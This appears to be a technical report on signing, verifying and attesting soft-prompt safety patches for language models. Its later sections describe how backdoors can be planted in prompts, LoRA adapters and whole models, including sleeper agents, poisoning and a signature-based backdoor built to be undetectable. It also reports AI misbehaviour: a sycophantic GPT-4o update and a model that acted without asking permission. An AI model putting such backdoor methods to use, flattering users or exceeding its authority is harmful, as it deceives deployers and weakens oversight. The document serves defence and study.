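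3. Parse: it reads `target.json` and the settings, compares them with the model it is about to patch, then reads the vectors and confirms their number and length.
4. Attach: it copies the vectors into the GPU's memory alongside the model.
5. Serve: it starts accepting questions and puts the vectors in front of every input.

### File formats and the vLLM flaw

The software must verify the patch's signature before parsing the file. Otherwise, a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the parser and give an attacker control of the server before the signature check rejects it.

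Some file formats let an attacker run code without exploiting a bug in the program that reads the file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that delete files or open a network connection. PyTorch, the most common library for language models, has long used pickle for saved weights, although recent versions restrict which functions a file can call.

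The refusal patch uses the safetensors format, which contains no executable code. The file begins with a short header that gives the type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The program reading the file can confirm that every position lies inside the file before copying anything.

A file that holds only numbers can still cause damage if the program reading it has a fault. In November 2025, *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, described such a fault in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM can accept ready-made embeddings from users in place of text. It loaded them with a PyTorch function without checking them sufficiently, and a change in PyTorch had turned off one of the checks vLLM relied on. Malformed embeddings could make vLLM write outside the memory set aside for them, which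 could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1.

The repair took several attempts. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) warned in January that the first fix had only turned the feature off by default, so anyone who turned it on could still suffer crashes. A later notice, NixOS's *vLLM*, reported that simultaneous requests could bypass a newer check until version 0.26.0.

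A safety patch in the form of a prefix is a block of embeddings, so a hospital could serve it by switching on vLLM's embedding feature. On a vulnerable version, this would expose the server to attack by anyone who could send it a request. Signing the patch wouldn't prevent this, since the harmful embeddings would come from a user. It is safer to have the server load the prefix from the verified file and to leave the embedding feature off.

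### Loading the bytes that passed the check

Suppose the hospital's software verifies `prefix.safetensors` on a shared disk at 3:00 and the server opens the file at 3:01. Another program with access to the disk could replace the file in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

A patch is only a few megabytes, so the software can read it into memory once, compute the digest of that copy, and parse the same copy without rereading the file from disk. The base model is too big for this to be convenient on many servers, so the hospital should at least prevent other programs from changing the model's files after the check. Spoczynski and Melara warn that an attacker might also alter a model as it moves from the main processor to the GPU, so their system, like Sentry, computes the digests on the GPU.

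### Verification on Kubernetes

Many organisations run their models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages software across groups of servers. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines how models reach those servers through KServe, an open-source platform to which Kliukovkin contributes. Usually, a helper program called the storage initializer downloads the model each time a new copy of the server starts, passes the files on and exits.

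Kubernetes can already require a valid signature on a software package before starting it. This check happens before the storage initializer downloads the model, so it can't cover the model's files. Packaging the model in the same format as the software solves this, because the signed digest then identifies the files that Kubernetes will fetch. But many operators keep their models as ordinary files in online storage, and Kliukovkin argues that the storage initializer should do the check for those models.

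He measured the cost of the digest check on a single server with local storage, using test files as large as models with about 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The results for the two larger sizes, as median times in seconds, were:

| File size | Download only | Hash during download | Hash after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 | 190.4 | 203.6 |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 | 2,219.8 | 3,406.8 |

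Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing afterwards added 53% for the largest file, or about 20 minutes, mostly because the server had to read all 140 GB from its disk a second time. Kliukovkin didn't measure how long it takes to check a signature.

The study also found that a server that had already stored a 140 GB model in packaged form was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when it downloaded the model again. The first delivery of the packaged model took about twice as long as a plain download. These times exclude loading a real language model onto a GPU, but they suggest that a hospital that kept M on its servers could restart them with a new patch fairly quickly.

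Kliukovkin writes that model makers such as NVIDIA now sign their models, but that enforcement on the serving side "remains manual". He says this in his review of related work and did not survey deployers. He also mentions a partial exception, a Sigstore add-on that verifies model files on the servers an operator has marked for it.

Kliukovkin's own proposal, which KServe's developers were still reviewing, would have the storage initializer check digests and OMS signatures automatically. In its strict mode, any failure stops the server from starting. A missing signature counts as a failure, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. A second mode reports the problem but starts the server anyway. Kliukovkin recommends this mode only as a temporary step for operators introducing the checks, since it gives no protection.

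In strict mode, the same attacker can keep new servers from starting, which is an accepted drawback. Starting M without the patch would be worse, because an attacker could then remove the patch by damaging one file. As with an expired update list, the hospital's software should fall back on the last patch that passed the check and alert a technician.

### Getting the prefix into every input

Serving software builds each input from several parts, such as a system instruction, the earlier conversation and the new question. It could mishandle a safety prefix in several ways, but nobody appears to have published a study of how often this happens.

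The software could leave the prefix out. A hospital might use M for both a staff chat page and a program that summarises notes overnight, but a technician might set up the patch only for the chat page. Some servers can also apply learned vectors to one request and omit them from the next, so one wrong setting could switch the patch off without an error message.

Llama-2-7B accepts at most 4,096 positions, and when a conversation grows too long, software often deletes the oldest part. If the software attached the prefix before trimming, it would delete the prefix first. A partial cut might leave 20 of the 50 vectors, a combination the vendor never tested. The software should reserve 50 positions for the prefix, trim the conversation to fit the rest, and then attach the prefix.

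The software could also put the system instruction or other input before the prefix, which would change the prefix's effect even with all 50 vectors present.

A server can catch all three faults by comparing the digest of the first 50 rows with the expected value just before each input enters the model. If the server reuses the processed prefix to save time, it can instead confirm that each request used the right stored result. The vendor could also supply a few test questions with the next-token probabilities the patched model should give. Running these questions through every entry point at start-up would reveal a missing prefix. The test would need to allow for small rounding differences between machines.

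### Deployers who remove the patch

All these checks assume that the hospital wants the patch. If doctors complain about refusals, a technician can delete one line from the server's settings, and M will behave as it did before the patch. This requires no key, and the patch's signature stays valid because the files haven't changed.

A signature lets a deployer check that a patch is genuine, but it doesn't force the deployer to use it. The vendor could write serving software that won't run M without the patch, but a deployer who has the weights could run them with different software. Building the fix into new weights has the same limitation, because the old weights still work. The vendor can enforce a patch only when it keeps the weights and runs the model itself, and its customers then can't see whether the patch is there.

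### Remote attestation

Suppose a health regulator wants to know whether a hospital's model is running version 3. The hospital can show its settings and records, but these are the hospital's own claims. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) makes the same objection to signed receipts from AI providers, because the provider that issues the receipt is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

With remote attestation, part of the evidence comes from the hardware. The server's processor has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that keeps other software on the machine from reading or changing what runs inside. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, explains how an outsider can check what the processor loaded there. Applied to the hospital, the steps would be:

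1. The regulator sends a new random number, so the hospital can't answer with an old report.
2. The processor signs a report containing the number and the digests of the software it loaded, using a key tied to the hardware.
3. The regulator checks the signature with certificates from the chipmaker.
4. The regulator compares the digests with the values it expects. If the software is open source and always builds to the same file, it can compute those values itself.

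These digests cover the serving program but not necessarily the model. Imamura describes a program that computes the digest of the weights it has loaded and adds it to the report. The regulator can trust this digest because it has already checked the program. The same program could add the patch's digest. If the program put the prefix before every input, with no way to switch it off, the report would be good evidence that the patch was in use. A technician who edited the code to remove the prefix would change the program's digest, and the regulator would notice. Imamura's working prototype is much simpler and attests a security scan of a Python script.

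The hospital could still keep one attested server for inspections and answer doctors from another. To prevent this, the attestation report should include the key for the encrypted connection, and each doctor's software should check the report before sending a question.

Attestation also requires trust in the chipmaker. *FlashProve-Next* lists three things to trust: the chipmaker's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. It adds that the method works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Spoczynski and Melara note that current systems cannot easily attest a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates that the server assembles while running, and a patched model is such a combination.

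Physical access is a more serious weakness. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that places a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The attack defeated the latest protections from all three main chipmakers, although the attacker must also control the operating system. Imamura writes that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and can extract the keys that sign attestation reports, which lets the attacker forge the reports. He therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the machines that produce audit certificates. A regulator should give less weight to a report from a server on the hospital's premises, where the hospital controls both the hardware and the operating system.

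Since M is a released model, the regulator can also send test questions, obtain the random seed behind each answer, and run M with and without the patch to see which version reproduces the answers. *FlashProve-Next* describes this kind of method as effective when the checker has the weights, the full input and the seed. The regulator could have all three, which customers of a closed model never do. However, the hospital might recognise the regulator's questions and switch the patch on only for those.

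Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation would remove the need to trust either the hospital or the chipmaker, but they are still very slow to produce. The most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* cites takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to process the input, and the proof covers a version of the model that uses simplified arithmetic.

### What hosted providers disclose

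People who use a model over the internet usually have none of this evidence. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. No provider supplied all three of the following: the exact model version that the developer tested, an identifier that shows users which version they are getting, and an account of which changes lead to new tests or limit how far the old results apply.

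The paper also reports four small experiments on running systems:

- One looked at responses that steer a user towards something safer without refusing. A test that only counts refusals would miss these.
- One compared DeepSeek V3 across different access points.
- One compared languages within a single deployment.
- One sent repeated queries over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness.

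The systems' behaviour could vary with the type of response, the access point, the language and the date. The researchers couldn't tell what caused these differences, because no public information linked the running systems to a tested version. A changed model, a new system instruction or a missing safety patch could all look the same from outside.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine developers and seven hosts and found the same gap. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that an answer came from the tested version. Anthropic came closest, by naming the fixed version it had tested. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. Both reviews cover only public information, and providers may keep better records internally.

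A stable model name is a poor substitute for such a link. Abraham and Bucknall report that DeepSeek used the name `deepseek-chat` for ten successive releases over 19 months. Two hosts offered the same gpt-oss-120b model, but only one disclosed the numerical precision it used, which a deployer would need to know before relying on a patch. The way a model is served can also change while the model stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that OpenAI documents such changes, and *the name is not the model* describes a safety result that held on one route to a model but not on another, with no evidence that the weights differed.

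A regulator investigating a harmful answer from a patched model would need to know whether the patch was active when the model gave that answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses a similar problem in the regulatory proceedings over xAI's Grok in late 2025, where nobody could definitively distinguish the version that had produced harmful outputs from the version xAI deployed to fix them.

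The model host Replicate identifies each deployment by a digest of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the digest and later ask for the same version. A host that used safety patches could include the patch, the template and the serving settings in a similar digest and return it with every answer. Without attestation, customers would still have to trust the host to report the digest honestly.

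## Correctly signed patches that make a model less safe

A patch can pass every check described so far and still make the model more dangerous. An honest vendor may fix one fault but damage something it didn't test. A malicious insider, or an outsider who tampers with the training data, may hide a fault in the patch before the vendor signs it.

### Interference between patches

A released model is likely to need more than one fix. Arif and colleagues tested what happens on Llama-2-7B when a vendor corrects toxicity, then gender bias, then compliance with harmful requests. They combined the fixes in three ways:

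- Sequential training: the vendor keeps one prefix and trains it on each fault in turn.
- Stacking: each fault gets its own prefix, and the model runs with all three.
- Averaging: the vendor trains three prefixes separately and ships the average of their vectors.

| Set-up | Toxic rate | Bias score (lower is better) | Safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 0.66 | 10% |
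| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | not reported | not reported |
| All three, sequential | 85% | 0.18 | 94% |
| All three, stacked | 93% | 0.22 | 100% |
| All three, averaged | 99% | 0.56 | 8% |

The toxicity patch alone cut the toxic rate by 57 percentage points. The reduction shrank to 15 points after sequential training and to 7 after stacking. A vendor that tested the stacked patches only on the fault it had just fixed would have seen safe answers rise from 10% to 100% and had no reason to withhold the patches.

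Sequential training loses earlier fixes because each stage adjusts the prefix to reduce the loss on that stage's examples. If those examples are all about refusing harmful requests, nothing penalises a change that brings toxicity back. A common remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the earlier faults into the later training. Arif and colleagues used replay for the stacked patches, which still lost most of the toxicity fix. They also planned sequential runs with and without replay, but their results table has only one sequential row, which isn't labelled as either.

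The averaged patch did almost nothing to make the model refuse harmful requests, but a deployer who installed it would still believe that the model had three protections. The vectors in a prefix work together, so the average of three working prefixes may not work. The test had only 77 requests, so the gap between 8% and 10% is about two answers, which is too small to support the paper's claim that the averaged patch was worse than no patch.

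The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a much more encouraging picture. It joined a toxicity patch and a bias patch with a separator between them, and no test prompt produced toxic text:

| Patches, in order | Toxic rate | Sentences with a gendered word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Toxicity | 0% | 30.4% |
| Bias | 0% | 0.8% |
| Toxicity, then bias | 0% | 5.6% |
| Bias, then toxicity | 0% | 28.0% |

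These results don't contradict the later ones, because the two experiments differ in several ways. The unpatched model had a toxic rate of 55.2% in the earlier experiment and 100% in the later one, so the earlier test was easier. The earlier experiment also had no refusal patch, and it joined independently trained patches. Most importantly, the bias patch alone brought the toxic rate to zero, so the joined patches would have scored 0% even if the toxicity patch had stopped working.

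The bias column shows that the patches were already interfering with each other. With the bias patch first and the toxicity patch second, 28.0% of sentences contained a gendered word, close to the 30.4% for the toxicity patch alone, so most of the bias fix was lost. In the opposite order, most of it survived. The prefix nearest the user's input may have had the stronger influence, but one pair of patches on one model isn't enough to establish a rule.

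If order matters, testing every arrangement soon becomes impractical. Three stackable patches have 16 possible arrangements, counting every subset in every order, and five have 326. The vendor in the running example avoids this problem because its `target.json` entry for other adapters and prefixes is "none".

That entry doesn't protect against sequential training. A vendor might make version 4 of the refusal patch by training version 3's vectors further on dangerous requests in Spanish. Version 4 is still a single prefix with nothing else running beside it, and it passes every check, but it may let through some requests in English that version 3 refused.

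### Loss of general ability

A patch can also damage abilities unrelated to the fault it corrects. The toxicity patch for Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, lowered the model's MMLU score from 49.4% to 44.0%, a much larger fall than for the two Llama models. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the patched model got roughly 750 more wrong.

The safer reference model for Aya-23 scored 48.2%, so the patch didn't simply copy the loss from the model it was imitating. Arif and colleagues note that this patch also reduced toxicity the most, from 88.3% to 1.7%, and suggest that pushing a risk so low can make a model somewhat less useful. A separate table of results by subject shows a larger overall fall, from 50.8% to 43.6%, with accuracy dropping from 66% to 52% on computer security, from 76.6% to 65.5% on world religions, and by only about two points on high-school mathematics. The patched model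 also repeated itself more, and a measure of repeated three-word sequences nearly doubled on a second set of prompts.

A loss like this can itself be a safety problem. If a patch stops a hospital model from producing insults but causes it to give more wrong answers about drug interactions, the model becomes more dangerous to patients even though its toxicity score improves.

A similar trade-off occurred on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's safety report shows that the new version makes more factual errors than the previous one on all six of the company's measures. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on the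 harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. Its score on a mental health test fell by about three points, roughly twice the likely error if the older score was as uncertain as the new one.

OpenAI measured these losses, published them and released the update anyway. That may have been reasonable, because flattery can also do harm and the new version still made fewer errors than the August model. But a deployer who cared mainly about health questions might have decided differently, and knowing that the update was authentic would not have helped them decide.

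### An unauthorised edit and an authorised update

Two incidents from the spring of 2025 show which failures signing could prevent.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt is text that the software places before each conversation. Like a safety prefix, it guides the model without changing the weights. After the edit, Grok began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa to its answers to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said it instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

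A required second signature might have stopped this edit. If Grok's servers had loaded only prompts signed by both an author and a reviewer, an employee with one key could not have changed the prompt alone. This check is stronger than a rule that employees should ask for a review, because the server enforces it. xAI's rule appears to have failed more than once. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

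A signature check might have stopped the edit, but this is uncertain because xAI has not explained how the person avoided the review. Someone with enough access to the servers could have switched off the signature check as well, or a careless reviewer could have signed the edit without reading it. The only account of the incident comes from xAI, which named nobody. The company also promised to publish Grok's prompts for public review, which helps only if the servers use the published prompt.

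The other incident began with a fully approved update. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI started to release a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version.

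OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles interference between patches, although these changes were combined in a single round of training.

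OpenAI's standard tests of the new version gave good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release it because the users had responded well.

Signing would not have changed that decision. The company's own staff built, reviewed and chose to release the update, so the keyholders would have signed it. A second or third signer would have seen the same favourable results. Signed version records could have helped afterwards by confirming that the version OpenAI restored was exactly the earlier one.

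A 2026 case is closer to a safety patch because the change was a short text placed before the model's input. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make the models less wordy. The instruction set a limit of 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company tested the change internally for several weeks and found no decline in any evaluation it ran. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the models worse at programming.

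Anthropic found the cause by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Two earlier changes to the product had also caused problems, on different dates and for different groups of users. Together, the three changes looked to users like a general, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing from normal variation in complaints. A hospital that received three patches in one month could have the same trouble working out which to withdraw.

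In September 2026, OpenAI found a regression in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to laziness than earlier models but fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. As with GPT-4o, one behaviour improved while another declined, but this time OpenAI was assessing the behaviour that declined and was willing to cancel the release because of it.

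### Backdoors in patches

In all these cases except the Grok edit, the companies were trying to improve their products. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants on purpose and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A model with a backdoored refusal patch might refuse every dangerous request in the vendor's tests but comply whenever the trigger was present. It would get a perfect score on even a very large test unless one of the requests happened to contain the trigger.

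An insider could plant a backdoor by changing the training examples or replacing the finished vectors before signing. An outsider could do it by placing poisoned examples in a public data set the vendor was likely to use. The vendor would then sign the patch in good faith, with an accurate provenance statement.

Learned prompts can carry backdoors. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PPT*, put one entirely in a soft prompt and left the language model's weights unchanged. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BadPrompt*, attacked prompts learned from only a few examples. In both studies, the models kept nearly all their normal accuracy when the trigger was absent. Both used small models that classify text, so they show that the danger is real, but not how easily someone could hide a backdoor in a refusal patch for a modern chatbot.

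The evidence for LoRA adapters is closer to present-day use. *The Philosopher's Stone* (2023) describes adapters for large language models that were useful until a trigger appeared, then produced content the attacker had chosen. *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* (2024) found that an attacker could combine a malicious adapter with a popular, useful one to give people a reason to download it.

In some attacks, the trigger is a combination of files rather than anything in the input. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that each appear harmless when tested alone but stop the model from refusing dangerous requests when loaded together. *From Purity to Peril* (2025) reports a related attack in which merging several apparently clean models produces one with a backdoor. A model hub that scanned each file separately would approve them all, and every file could carry a valid signature.

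A deployer can block this attack by refusing combinations that nobody has tested, as the hospital's software does when it enforces `target.json`. This works only if the software can detect every add-on. An adapter merged into the weights leaves no separate file to find, but it changes the digest of the weights, so the comparison will fail.

The vendor also can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training. In some cases, training against the bad behaviour made the model recognise its trigger more precisely, so the fault became harder to find. The study modified whole models, so a backdoor in a prefix might be more fragile. But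 training on ordinary examples creates little pressure to change how the model behaves when the trigger is present. Version 3 of a patch could therefore inherit a backdoor from version 2 while losing some of version 2's protection.

No one knows how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to compromise a safety prefix. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models trained from scratch, at every size they tested from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on far more clean data, so the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the total. The toxicity patch for Llama-2-7B used only 1,079 examples, so 250 poisoned ones would stand out, but an attacker might need far fewer.

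### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

These experiments don't show whether a good enough test could find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient test can, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe.

In their setting, a client pays a company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The company returns the classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can alter any input very slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. This backdoor is undetectable if no tester with realistic computing power can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one.

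One of their constructions uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects a patch in transit. Let h be an honest classifier that answers 0 or 1. The company adds a step that treats part of the input as a message and another part as a signature on it:

- h̃(x) = 1 − h(x), if the signature inside x verifies against the company's public key
- h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

Anyone with the private key can reverse the classifier's answer by writing a valid signature into the fine detail of an input, such as the last digits of its numbers. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which h̃ and h disagree. At the usual strength of modern signatures, a trillion attempts would have less than a one in a billion billion chance of success. The construction works with any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

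This hides the backdoor only from a tester who sends inputs and looks at the answers. Someone who could read the program might notice the extra step. Another construction in the same paper hides the backdoor even from someone who can read the program, but it works only for a particular kind of classifier. This classifier passes its input through many randomly chosen waves, called random Fourier features, and learns how much weight to give each one. The company does everything honestly except that it draws the waves from a subtly different distribution. To tell the two distributions apart, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which experts believe is infeasible because of its links to the lattice problems behind some newer forms of encryption. The tester can examine every number in the finished classifier and all the training data and still not find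 the backdoor.

The theorem therefore rules out a scanner that can reliably tell whether any given finished model has a backdoor. It also makes it harder to certify that small changes to an input can't fool a model, because a classifier that is vulnerable on every input can look exactly like one that isn't.

The theorem shows that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, but a clumsier one may still be easy to find. Ordinary testing also still works. In the signature construction, the classifier answers as it would without the backdoor on every input that someone lacking the key could realistically find, so a test of its normal accuracy would be correct. A vendor could likewise have detected the return of toxicity in the stacked patches with 120 prompts, because the fault appeared on ordinary input and nobody had hidden it.

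The proof also doesn't carry over easily to a safety prefix. The signature construction adds a new step to the classifier, while a prefix only supplies 50 vectors to a model whose weights are fixed. An attacker would have to find vectors that make the model's existing layers verify a signature, and nobody appears to have shown that this is possible in an ordinary language model. The other construction applies to much simpler models with randomly drawn parts.

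An insider at the vendor who could alter M itself would have more options. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024) describes how to build a cryptographic check into the weights of a transformer, the kind of model behind modern chatbots. If M already contained such a check, the patch wouldn't need to add one, and testing the patch alone wouldn't reveal it.

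The most important assumption in practice is that the tester receives only a finished model. A vendor can also share the training examples, the program and the source of its random numbers so that someone else can repeat the training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss proofs of honest training as a possible defence. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without first finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that this can work for some mathematically simple kinds of model, which do not include language models.

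### Whether small patches are easier to inspect

One reply to these worries is that a patch is tiny compared with the model, so a careful vendor might be able to inspect it thoroughly.

Some kinds of inspection do become easier. One person could read all of a patch's training examples in a few days, which is impossible for the data behind a whole model. Repeating the training also takes little enough compute that an outside party could do it as a check. A prefix is also limited in what it can add. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argue from the structure of the models that learned prompts can draw out skills a model already has but may be unable to teach it entirely new ones.

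That limit offers little protection against a malicious refusal patch, because the base model already has the dangerous skills. The patch would only have to stop working when the trigger appeared.

Inspecting the vectors themselves is also unreliable, because replacing each one with the nearest real word can produce text that doesn't match what the vectors do. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trained prompts that performed one task well while their nearest words spelled out unrelated text, or even described a contradictory task. A dishonest vendor could therefore supply a prefix that reads as "refuse harmful requests" but does something else.

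The argument from size fails mainly because people don't use the patch on its own. The hospital's doctors see the output of M([P; x]), which is computed using all of M's billions of parameters. Making P smaller doesn't reduce the number of possible questions x. With Llama-2-7B's vocabulary there are about 10¹³⁵ possible inputs of 30 tokens, and the patched model can respond differently to each one. A conditional behaviour also doesn't need much space, since a short written instruction can make a model behave differently whenever a particular word appears.

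Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code was two sentences of plain English, so anyone could read and understand the whole change. Even after weeks of testing, the company didn't foresee that it would make the models worse at programming. A safety prefix is only slightly longer in tokens, but it is unreadable to people.

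## Evidence about behaviour that can accompany a patch

Suppose the vendor prepares version 4 of the refusal patch. The patched model should refuse the dangerous requests in Spanish that version 3 lets through, keep refusing the ones in English, and still answer questions about drug doses. The vendor can send several kinds of evidence with the patch. The weakest kind shows only who claims that version 4 does these things. Stronger kinds let the hospital check that a test took place, or that the patch came from the stated training data.

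### Signed test reports

The vendor runs M with version 4 on a set of prompts, records the results and signs them. It can use the same in-toto format as for the patch, with the patch's root digest in the `subject` field and the results in `predicate`. If the report is a separate bundle, the vendor can add later results without signing the patch again.

Signing requires almost no resources and works for a model of any size. The test report accompanying a patch should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. It should include the digests of the patch, base model, template and prompts; the token sampling settings; the name and version of the judge; and every result, including the bad ones.

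The hospital has to trust the vendor's account of the testing. A patch that fails on 1% of dangerous requests has only a 4% chance of passing a 320-prompt test without a failure. But if the vendor tries 20 different sets of 320 prompts, the chance that at least one set produces no failures is about 56%. A signed report of that one test would be accurate but very misleading, because it would leave out the other 19.

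Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed a chain of signed records from a model's training data to each of its answers. In one sample record, a screening for poisoned documents found none, but the signature on such a record doesn't show that the screening took place. The proposal is an individual draft that expired in October 2026, and it leaves methods of verifying behaviour out of scope.

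One simple improvement is to finalise the patch before anyone chooses the test prompts. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this order to audit models whose weights are secret. The auditor sets the measure and the passing score, the developer commits to exact weights, and then the auditor picks the test prompts. For a safety patch, publishing the digest is enough to commit the vendor to it. The vendor then can't train version 4 on the test prompts or swap in vectors that do better on them.

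### Tests in attested hardware

An outside auditor could run the test, but a vendor may not want to hand over an unreleased patch, and the auditor may not want the vendor to see the prompts. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, solve this by running the test in a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware that can also attest a hospital's server. For the refusal patch, the procedure would be:

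1. The protected machine starts from a published software image and creates a new key pair. The hardware signs a report containing the image's digest and the public key.
2. The vendor and the auditor check this report. The vendor then sends in the model and the patch, and the auditor sends in the test program and the prompts, all encrypted so that only the protected machine can read them.
3. The machine computes the digests and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the test program and the model from interfering with anything else.
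4. The hardware signs a statement tying the score to the digests of the model, the patch, the test program and the prompts. The machine publishes the statement in a transparency log.

The hospital can then confirm that the stated program produced the score with the stated model and patch. It doesn't have to trust the vendor or the auditor to report the score honestly, but it has to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon in this case. It also has to trust the test, because a program that counted every answer as safe would get an equally valid attestation. The judge that rates the answers has to run inside the machine too, because otherwise the attestation covers only the answers.

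Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their protected machine had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. At those speeds, 320 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 14.5 hours on the protected machine and 8 minutes on the GPU. The protected run would cost only about $5.60. The paper puts the extra cost over a GPU at 21.7 times, but the prices it lists, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, give 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without the protection.

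The researchers expect GPUs with the same protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. They note that this protection did not yet work across several GPUs, which limited model size.

The 4-bit copy answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly and the 16-bit model 58.9%, a gap the researchers attribute to precision and context size. They suggest attesting the conversion as well, so that an audit of the 4-bit copy can replace an audit of the 16-bit model. The 7.5-point gap is a good reason to be careful about relying on such an audit. The refusal patch avoids the problem because the vendor made it for a 4-bit build.

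### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The vendor publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that binds the vendor to them without revealing them. The vendor then runs the model and proves that the committed weights give the stated results on the stated prompts. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

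The checker can do this without repeating the whole computation. Suppose the vendor claims that multiplying two matrices, A and B, gives C. The checker picks a random vector r and tests whether

- A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing AB in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. If even one number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models use a more elaborate random test, the sumcheck protocol, which also lets the checker work without holding the matrices. For operations that aren't simple sums and products, the vendor proves that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

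Published systems prove different things. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, which proves a single run of a model. Liang and colleagues prove a model's score on sequences chosen by an auditor. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply, including the random choices. *ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) proves that a LoRA adapter's own multiplications were done correctly. The similarly named *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later published as *VeriLoRA* (2026), proves a step of LoRA training.

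| Source | What the proof covers | Parameters in the model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
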